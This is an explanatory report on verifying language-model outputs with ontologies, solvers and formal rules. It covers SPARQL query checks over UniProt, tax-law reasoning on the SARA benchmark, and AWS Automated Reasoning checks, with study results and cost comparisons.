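Models do worse when they have no data to copy the structure from. *CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write ontologies from lists of questions that the ontology should be able to answer, then compared the results with parts of expert-built ontologies. The models' average scores, which combine precision and recall, were 60 out of 100 for classes, 32 for properties and 17 for the hierarchy of classes and properties. They produced everything needed to answer a question only about 2% of the time, so ontologies like these would be unreliable for checking queries.

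### Planted faults and the errors no ontology sees

All the checks caught a larger share of planted faults than of real errors, and the kind of fault made a large difference:

| Planted fault | Query returned no rows | Curated | Data-derived | Machine-written, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 81% | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| Item of the wrong type | 80% | 55% | 78% | 50% |
| Another item of the same type | 47% | 3% | 6% | 0% |
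| Change of meaning | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None (correct query flagged by mistake) | 0% | 15% | 10% | 1% |

Retrying whenever a query returned nothing would have caught 79% of the planted faults overall with no false alarms, compared with 60% for the curated check and 76% for the data-derived check. But it caught only 2.5% of the models' real errors, because their wrong queries almost always returned plausible results. Testing a check only on planted faults would therefore greatly overstate its usefulness.

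The curated ontology did worse in the registered comparisons. When each question counted equally, it wrongly flagged 8.6 percentage points more of the correct queries than the data-derived ontology did, and it caught 22 points fewer of the wrong-type faults. It also wrongly flagged 15.7 points more of the correct queries than the masked machine-written ontologies did.

The comparison with the data-derived ontology was not quite even. That ontology came from the same database the researchers used for the test, so it accepts any pattern that is common there. The researchers also used its map of which classes and properties occur together to create the wrong-type faults, choosing replacements either two or four steps away. The gap between the two ontologies in faults caught came from the more distant replacements. For the nearer ones, it was only 1.3 points, which could be chance.

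Neither point excuses the curated ontology's false alarms, since a developer can derive a schema from almost any database. But with a derived schema, the software will accept a mistake as normal if curators make it in five entries, and this test could not expose that weakness.

None of the three approaches in the table caught any of the 245 changes of meaning. A query for the smallest value uses the same classes and properties as one for the largest, so type tests cannot detect the change. One ontology that Claude wrote from the real names caught 26% of these faults, but it flagged almost everything more often than the others did, including 29% of the correct queries, so some of those catches may have been luck.

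The errors that the checks missed in real answers were similar. Two annotators independently classified 64 wrong answers from UniProt and three other public graphs that no check had flagged. They agreed on 41, of which 21 followed the wrong path through the graph, like the query for Dublin's founder, and 13 used the wrong filter or scope. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54), so the exact split is uncertain. But in their judgement, testing types could have caught almost none of the missed errors, even with a perfect ontology.

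### Why the curated ontology flags correct answers

The researchers switched on the curated ontology's tests in stages to see which ones raised the false alarms:

| Tests in use | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Classes, domains and ranges | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| All of these, and every term declared | 18.9% | 16.8% |

The rule that the ontology must declare every term caused the most false alarms. Two annotators also examined 32 correct answers that curated checks had flagged, again from four graphs, and agreed on the cause of 28. They attributed 17 of those to an undeclared term, as with Dublin's population. The data in Rhea, a curated database of biochemical reactions, use four undeclared properties at least 15,000 times each, and the check flags every correct answer that needs one of them.

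Dropping the rule would remove many false alarms, but the curated check would also miss more than half of the errors it now catches, because the rule detects names that a model has invented. Flags from this rule and the class tests were right more often than random flags, but those from the domain and range tests were not.

The annotators attributed the other 11 false alarms to reading an open description as a strict constraint. UniProt's ontology uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which makes the open-world assumption that a missing statement may still be true. Declaring in OWL that birth dates belong to people lets a reasoner conclude that anything with a birth date is a person, but does not forbid anything by itself. If the data gave Dublin a birth date and did not list it as a city, the reasoner would conclude that Dublin is a person and report no error. A contradiction arises only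 because Dublin is listed as a city and another statement says that no city is a person.

The checking program treats the same domain statement as a rule that the item must already be recorded as a person. If a curator left out that record, a correct answer breaks the rule. Orzechowski and colleagues call this a mismatch, and use "contradiction" only for a conflict under both readings. UniProt's ontology has only seven pairs of disjoint classes, and they added no flags beyond those other tests had already raised.

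The Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which helps to run UniProt, had already avoided OWL in its own question-answering system. In *LLM-based SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language over Federated Knowledge Graphs*, Emonet, Bolleman and colleagues (2024) explain that a database may not use everything its ontology describes, so they derived a schema from the database's contents. Their check made little difference in a trial of 13 questions, each asked three times. It raised GPT-4o's correct answers from 33 to 34 out of 39 and lowered those of the smaller GPT-4o mini from 13 to 11.

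Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL-LLM*, report that a later version of the system scored lower without its check. They acknowledge that the check cannot guarantee that a query has the right meaning. In the Kraków test, the check flagged 5.5% of the wrong answers and 6.5% of the right ones, slightly worse than chance.

The rules from Allemang and Sequeda's insurance check did not transfer well either. All eight together flagged 88% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. The insurance ontology and its mapping were made for the tables that GPT-4 was querying, which probably explains much of the difference.

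Some conflicts are real contradictions between UniProt's ontology and its data. The ontology declares that the "maximum" property holds a decimal number, but UniProt's statistics on its live database list the stored values as integers. In the copy that Orzechowski and colleagues used, all 139 values were integers. A strict test treats 500 and 500.0 nanometres as different types of value, even though they mean the same thing to a biologist, so it could flag a correct answer about the light that a protein in the eye absorbs.

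The annotators did not attribute any of the false alarms in their sample to such a clash, so the integer example shows a possible error in an expert-made ontology, not necessarily a typical one. The error is also easy to fix, because a person can find the faulty statement and correct it, as with the protein missing from one of DXplain's profiles. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers test an ontology against their own data before each release. They did not test a corrected version of UniProt's ontology, so their results apply only to the published version, and a better-curated one might perform much better.

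### What a flag does to the answer

A false alarm does harm only if someone acts on it, and in the study each flag led to one retry. The model received notice that its answer had been set aside, along with either the specific objection or a general request to check again, and then gave a final answer.

Given the curated check's specific objections, the models fixed 28 of the 99 wrong answers it had flagged (28.3%) and made only five of about 480 right ones wrong (1.0%). This is better than work on SQL would suggest, since according to *ErrorLLM* (2026), models told to correct a query that is already correct tend to change it and get it wrong.

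The net gain was 23 answers out of 3,383, or less than one percentage point. But a typical retry after a curated flag used about 66,000 tokens, and more than four in five of these retries were for answers that were already right. The general request fixed 20 answers and made one right answer wrong, and the registered comparison showed no reliable difference between the two messages. Combining the curated and data-derived checks caught only three more wrong answers than the curated check alone and raised 28 more false alarms.

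A language model can also do the judging. In this version, the agent's own model read the question, the query, the results and the answer, and decided whether the answer was right. This judge was much better at finding errors, but acting on its verdicts did more harm than good:

| Check that triggered the retry | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
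| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 28 | 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 40 | 83 |

The judge can detect a change of meaning because it reads the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the planted faults and caught all 41 changes of meaning they were given. But on real answers, when the models received the judge's reasons, they abandoned almost a fifth of the correct answers it had flagged. The study does not explain why. A model may be more likely to change its answer in response to an argument about the content than a complaint about an undeclared term, especially when the argument came from the same model.

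The judge's flags could still be useful if a person reviewed them, since about 31% fell on wrong answers, compared with roughly one in six for the curated check. But the judge would need a model call for every answer, while the ontology checks need none.

### The ontology as background reading

A developer can also put the ontology in the model's prompt, so the model sees the names and relations before it writes a query. On average, the seven models answered 2.1 percentage points more questions correctly with the data-derived ontology than with the curated one. The comparison was registered, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

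One weak model accounts for more than half of it. Gemma-4-31B scored 16% with no ontology, 44% with the curated one and 53% with the data-derived one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95% and 96% in all three cases, so either ontology added little for a strong model. The advantage of the data-derived ontology also did not carry over to Rhea, where it helped only the two weakest models.

Using the same ontology in the prompt and as the check seems to weaken the check. The share of errors that the curated check caught was 14 points lower when models had read the curated ontology than when they had read the data-derived one. A model that has read the rules presumably writes queries that obey them, even when the queries are wrong. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore also looked at a mixed set-up, with the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one as the check. In this set-up, one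 retry raised accuracy by 1.0 point on UniProt but lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy by 3.8 points on a corporate graph.

### Other databases and questions that people wrote

The curated check raised even more false alarms on some other databases. On Rhea, it flagged 23% to 63% of the correct answers, depending on the model. On a private graph of nearly a billion facts, it flagged 56% to 73% of them, mostly because the data and the ontology used different names for the same things.

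After an expert spent three hours matching 115 of the private ontology's terms to the names in the data, false alarms rose to between 70% and 85%, perhaps because tests that previously had no matching data could now run. Outsiders cannot inspect this graph, and none of these further results were among the registered claims, but the results suggest that UniProt was not an unusually bad case.

Questions from working scientists gave a somewhat better result. *A large collection of bioinformatics question-query pairs over federated knowledge graphs* (Mendes de Farias and Sima, 2024) presents more than 1,000 questions, each with its query, that people at the Swiss institute wrote over several years. Orzechowski and colleagues gave two models 170 of the UniProt questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 12% of these correctly, compared with 96% of the template questions.

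The curated check did better with so many errors to find. It flagged 34% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, and its flags were correct 8.7 percentage points more often than random ones. The language-model judge flagged 53% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. There were few right answers, so the false-alarm rates are rough. On 101 questions about Rhea, the curated check flagged 42% of Sonnet's wrong answers and the same share of its right ones.

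## Tax law and company policy written as formal rules

The ontology check on UniProt missed queries that used the right terms to look up the wrong thing. Unlike an ontology, tax laws and company policies contain rules that lead to an answer, such as the amount a person owes. If experts write those rules in logic, a program called a solver can apply them to the facts of a case and list every step. A person's description of the case still has to be turned into facts, and in most recent systems a language model does this.

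### A two-line tax law

An invented country has this tax law:

1. A person pays 20% of income above $10,000, or above $20,000 if married at the end of the year.
2. A person with a court decree of separation does not count as married.

Written as logic, it becomes two rules:

```
Rule 1: IF a person has a spouse
        AND no decree of separation dates from 31 December or earlier
        THEN the person counts as married.
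Rule 2: IF the person counts as married
        THEN tax = 20% × (income − 20,000);
        OTHERWISE tax = 20% × (income − 10,000).
```

Ana earned $50,000 in 2024. She and her husband Ben split up that March, and a court granted them a decree of separation the following January. To find her tax for 2024, a language model turns the story into facts:

```
spouse(ana, ben)
decree_of_separation(ana, ben, January 2025)
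income(ana, 2024, 50000)
```

The solver works backwards from the question. Rule 2 depends on whether Ana counts as married, so the solver checks Rule 1. Ana has a spouse, and the only decree dates from after 31 December 2024, so she counts as married. Her tax is 20% × (50,000 − 20,000) = $6,000, which is correct.

If the language model translates "the following January" as January 2024, Rule 1 no longer makes Ana married, and Rule 2 gives 20% × (50,000 − 10,000) = $8,000. Ana would overpay by $2,000, although every step of the reasoning is valid. As with the notebook filed under stationery, the error is in the translation, and the solver, which never receives the story, can't detect it.

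### A program that solved every case

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They simplified nine sections of the US federal tax code, on matters such as marriage, dependents and deductions, and wrote 376 short cases. In 276 of them the question is whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes.

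The researchers also translated every section and every case by hand into Prolog, a programming language that stores facts and rules and searches for a proof. Their program answered all 376 cases correctly. Because people had written the facts as well as the rules, this result shows that logic can express the simplified law, but not that a system could extract the facts from a taxpayer's story.

The language models of 2020 scored between 47% and 55% on the yes-or-no test questions, where guessing scores 50%. On tax amounts they did about as well as a program that always answered $11,023, and removing the statutes from their input made little difference. Holzenberger and colleagues still saw drawbacks in their own program, because experts have to write it, somebody has to translate the facts into a form it can process, and "small mistakes can lead to catastrophic failure".

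### Translating the statute, the facts or neither

Five years later, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, ran newer models on the 100 tax-amount cases, using three methods:

- **Direct answer.** The prompt contains all nine sections, the story and the question, and the model works out the tax itself. This resembles RAG with a search that never misses.
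- **Translate everything.** The model writes a Prolog program for both the statute and the facts. If the program fails to run or takes more than ten seconds, the system refuses to answer.
- **Translate the facts.** The model writes only the facts, and Prolog applies the hand-written rules from 2020. The prompt also includes hand-made translations of the five most similar cases.

An answer counted as right only if it matched the true amount to the dollar. The last column gives the average cost of errors and refusals per case:

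| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| | Translate everything | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| | Translate the facts | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| | Translate everything | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| | Translate the facts | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
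| | Translate everything | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| | Translate the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

With the hand-written rules, GPT-5 answered 95 cases and got 9% of them wrong, compared with 24% when it answered directly. When it also had to write the rules, it answered only 66 cases and got 20% of them wrong, so a program that ran was only slightly more likely to be right than a direct answer. The gap was much larger for o3, whose programs were right 83% of the time when they ran, compared with 56% for its direct answers.

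Some of the gain came from the hand-written rules and some from the five worked examples the models also saw. Holzenberger and colleagues had made the tax-amount cases by recombining pairs of other cases, so the examples probably resembled the test cases more closely than real taxpayers' cases resemble each other. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, did worse with the method, getting 74 cases right when it answered directly and 40 when it translated the facts. A later benchmark, *DeonticBench* (2026), reuses SARA cases but makes models write the rules as well, which its makers consider more realistic.

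### Putting a price on errors and refusals

Jurayj and colleagues imagine a firm that files people's taxes and pays for its own mistakes. Their price list is as follows:

| Outcome | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| Tax set too high | The full overpayment |
| Tax set too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever is greater | 20% of the shortfall, as in US penalty law |
| Tax set too low by less than that | Nothing |
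| Refusal | $270, the average American's cost of filing |

Mistranslating the date in Ana's case would cost the firm $2,000. The opposite mistake, calculating her tax as $6,000 when she owed $8,000, would cost it nothing. A firm would pay $270 per case if it refused every case, and over $16,000 if it told everybody to pay no tax.

The size of the errors affects the average more than their number. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each refused five cases when translating the facts, which added $13.50 to each model's average. GPT-5's nine wrong answers added $2.28, while GPT-4.1's eight added $234. With only 100 cases, a few large errors can decide the ranking. The 90% interval around GPT-4.1's average of $248 is plus or minus $342.

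The researchers also tried running a model twice and refusing whenever the two answers differed. This lowered GPT-4.1's cost to $40, with 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones, because it removed the expensive mistakes. It raised GPT-5's cost from $16 to $29, because the extra refusals cost more than the few dollars saved by avoiding that model's cheap mistakes. (The paper's text attributes the $16 to two matching runs, but its results table lists it under a single run.) The strictest combination accepted GPT-4.1's direct answer only when it matched the one from translated facts. It made no errors but refused 53 cases, so it cost $143.

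These prices do not include the cost of writing the rules. They also apply to a simplified law, so the $16 is not an estimate of what a real tax service would cost.

### Newer models, changed numbers and contradictory stories

Strong models that answer directly are now much closer in accuracy to models that use a solver. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Bloomberg, compared direct answers with a method in which the model translates the facts and a solver applies hand-written rules. On tax amounts, GPT-4o scored 10% directly and 82% with the solver, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% and 88%, and GPT-5.1 scored 82% and 83%.

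All 12 models did better on the yes-or-no questions without the solver. The gap was widest on questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependent. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% without the solver and 80% with it. The hard part of such questions is describing the situation, which the language model does in both designs. With the solver, it also has to fit the description into a fixed set of terms.

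SARA has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen it in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by asking models to pick out the original wording of a case from among altered copies. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least 90% of the time after a correction for chance. The researchers then changed numbers in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions involving arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 99% to 75% when it answered directly, but stayed at 98% when it used the solver.

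Memorization may not explain the whole drop. The new false statements were only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax, so even a small arithmetic error could lead to a wrong answer. The answer key also came from the changed Prolog rules, so the solver's rules could not be wrong. On tax amounts, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell 8 points when it answered directly and 7 points when it used the solver.

Real case descriptions also contain contradictions. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) added a conflicting fact to each of a set of SARA cases, such as "Alice and Bob file jointly" in a case where they file separately. The four most accurate of the six models tested usually ignored the conflict, giving the original answer without warning between 63% and 76% of the time. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.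 When a fact was missing, such as a person's income, they nearly always declined to answer.

A solver can detect a contradiction like this without a separate request, provided that the language model records both facts and a rule forbids the combination. If the model omits one of the facts, the solver finds no contradiction and answers as usual.

### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool that uses logic to check answers after a chatbot has written them. AWS says in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that the tool offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. It updates a 2025 paper of the same title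 by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, and nearly all of the researchers work for AWS.

The company uploads its policy document. Software splits it into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables, such as "isLowSeason", and rules that connect them. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing. Staff can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them with sample questions. The system can also run without this review.

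When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the exchange into premises (the facts of the customer's case) and a conclusion (the chatbot's claim). The solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

An and colleagues give the example of a park. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that will pay for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. Admission in the low season is $37.50. A senior gets 40% off but pays a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%:

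(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75

That is 35 cents too much. But the policy also lets visitors pay up to half the fee with credits that cost 60 cents and count as a dollar, though anyone who uses them gets only 25% off. The fee is then 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The senior can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash:

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = $35.34

The visit is affordable, so the chatbot's "no" does not follow from the policy. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives one scenario in which the senior gets in and one in which she doesn't. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

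To reduce translation errors, three language models translate each exchange separately. The solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if they use different formulas. By default, all three must agree before the system gives a verdict on the content. With Ana's decree, all three models would have to write the wrong year for the error to get through, though models can share a misreading. The possible verdicts are:

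| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises guarantee the conclusion |
| Invalid | They rule the conclusion out |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

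### How often "valid" is right, and how often the check misses a valid answer

An and colleagues tested the check on 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, and ran each one three times. They made the faulty answers by removing, reversing or merging the conditions in correct ones, which may not match the mistakes chatbots make. No person had reviewed the rules. In total, 1,131 of the 1,689 verdicts concerned valid answers. The check returned "valid" 179 times, and 10 of those verdicts were wrong. That gives three very different scores:

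soundness, as Amazon defines it = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

precision, how often "valid" is right = 169/179 = 94.4%

recall, the share of valid answers recognised = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

Amazon's soundness score is based on wrong approvals as a share of all verdicts, so a check that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report recall as well. They chose the measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to be wrongly approved. A person who has just received a "valid" verdict needs to know the precision, which is the share of approvals that were correct. About one approval in 18 was wrong.

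The researchers also tested language models that judged the answers by reading the policy as ordinary text:

| Check | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Logic, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

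Requiring three translations to agree cut the logic check's wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved its right ones, from 317 to 169. The single judge with extended reasoning approved 622 valid answers and 49 faulty ones, which is 453 more valid answers and 39 more faulty ones than the three-translation logic check. The logic check is the better choice only if a wrong approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as a right one does good, which could be true for a bank whose chatbot wrongly promises an interest-free loan.

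AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". In An's test, the check correctly sorted 42% of valid and faulty answers, because it withheld approval from 962 valid ones. The 99% resembles the soundness figure, and a customer could easily mistake it for the share of correct verdicts.

When the check doesn't approve an answer, a chatbot can revise it using the solver's scenarios. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. But "valid" here means that the answer passed the same check, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the new answers were right. On the 563 questions, the published figures imply that three language-model judges rejected about four in ten of the revised answers that had passed the check. The judges make mistakes too, so the true share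 of errors is unclear.

Even a correct "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may find the claim valid. The tool reports its findings without blocking anything, so the company has to decide what its chatbot does with them.

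### The cost of writing rules and keeping them current

The best evidence on reviewing rules comes from an airline's refund policy, which An and colleagues tested with 62 statements and answers. With the automatically written rules, the check approved 11 of the 44 valid items and two invalid ones. After reviewers spent several person-hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 valid items and no invalid ones. The reviewers had used about two-thirds of the test items while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

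Much of the reviewers' work concerned exceptions. Early in its policy, the airline refuses refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later it allows them in special circumstances, such as when staff deny a passenger boarding. The software had turned both statements into unconditional rules that contradicted each other, so the check returned "impossible" for a passenger who was denied boarding. The invented shop's return policy posed the same problem for RAG.

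Longer documents give reviewers far more to check. Amazon's software produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from 274 pages of a real policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that if a variable counts months and its description omits the unit, the software may record "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. AWS also advises customers to check rules drafted by a language model, because the model can invent rules or drop exceptions.

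In June 2026, AWS added a feature that changes a policy's rules until they pass the customer's own tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This saves work, but rules that pass a short list of tests can still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover.

Writing tax law as formal rules at full scale takes a lot of money and time. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the US tax agency's free filing service, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. The rules also change every year. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, grew from 14,114 lines of code for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025. A 2025 law, for example, lets most taxpayers deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes, but the limit shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000 until it reaches $10,000.

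Han and colleagues had language models write the program. Each box on a tax form became a small function, which a model wrote from the official instructions. The researchers ran the program on practice returns with a known value for every box, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. They then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had prepared separately. For tax year 2025, these shares of returns were entirely correct:

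| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fills in the return | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Model fills in the return, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Model writes a program, first attempt | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Program after box-by-box repair | 100% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Program after general debugging | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |

This is one of the few tests that compared formal rules with a system that could look things up. With all three models, the programs scored higher than the web-search version once the models had repaired them, although the web-search version had no practice returns to learn from. The systems may not have been tested on the same returns, because the paper describes 51 test returns but the percentages fit 50 for the first two rows and 40 for the others. The taxpayers' details were also supplied as form entries, so the test did not require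 converting a written description into formal inputs.

An error in a rule affects every case that uses it. GPT-5.5's repaired program for 2024 got only 35% of returns right, mainly because one function calculated the refund incorrectly. Tests can also miss rare situations. The practice returns for 2025 used 93% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths for people in different circumstances. The final test returns used only 73% of the branches.

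To look for hidden errors, Han and colleagues sampled 50 functions by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI agent try to prove that each matched the reference code. The agent proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Six came from Claude's mistakes and one from an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

### Words that resist a rule

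Tax forms are unusually easy to formalize because officials have already turned the law into steps that ordinary people can follow. SARA also avoids much of the difficulty of formalizing law, because Holzenberger and colleagues chose sections with plenty of official guidance and simplified them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the vagueness that remains in legal language its open texture. AWS describes a similar limit to its method, which it says "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment".

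A company might reimburse "reasonable" hotel costs. The rule's author could replace "reasonable" with a limit of $200 a night, which a solver can apply exactly. But this changes the policy. An employee who paid $210 in an expensive city during a trade fair would lose a reimbursement that a manager would have approved.

The author could instead create a variable called "isReasonable" and leave the language model to set it when it translates a claim. The solver would then prove that the company must refund the cost, but the model would have classed the cost as reasonable without any rule. Even if three models agreed on the value, it would still be a judgement. A RAG chatbot that reads the same policy has to make that judgement too, but its answer does not come with a proof that makes the judgement look like a deduction.
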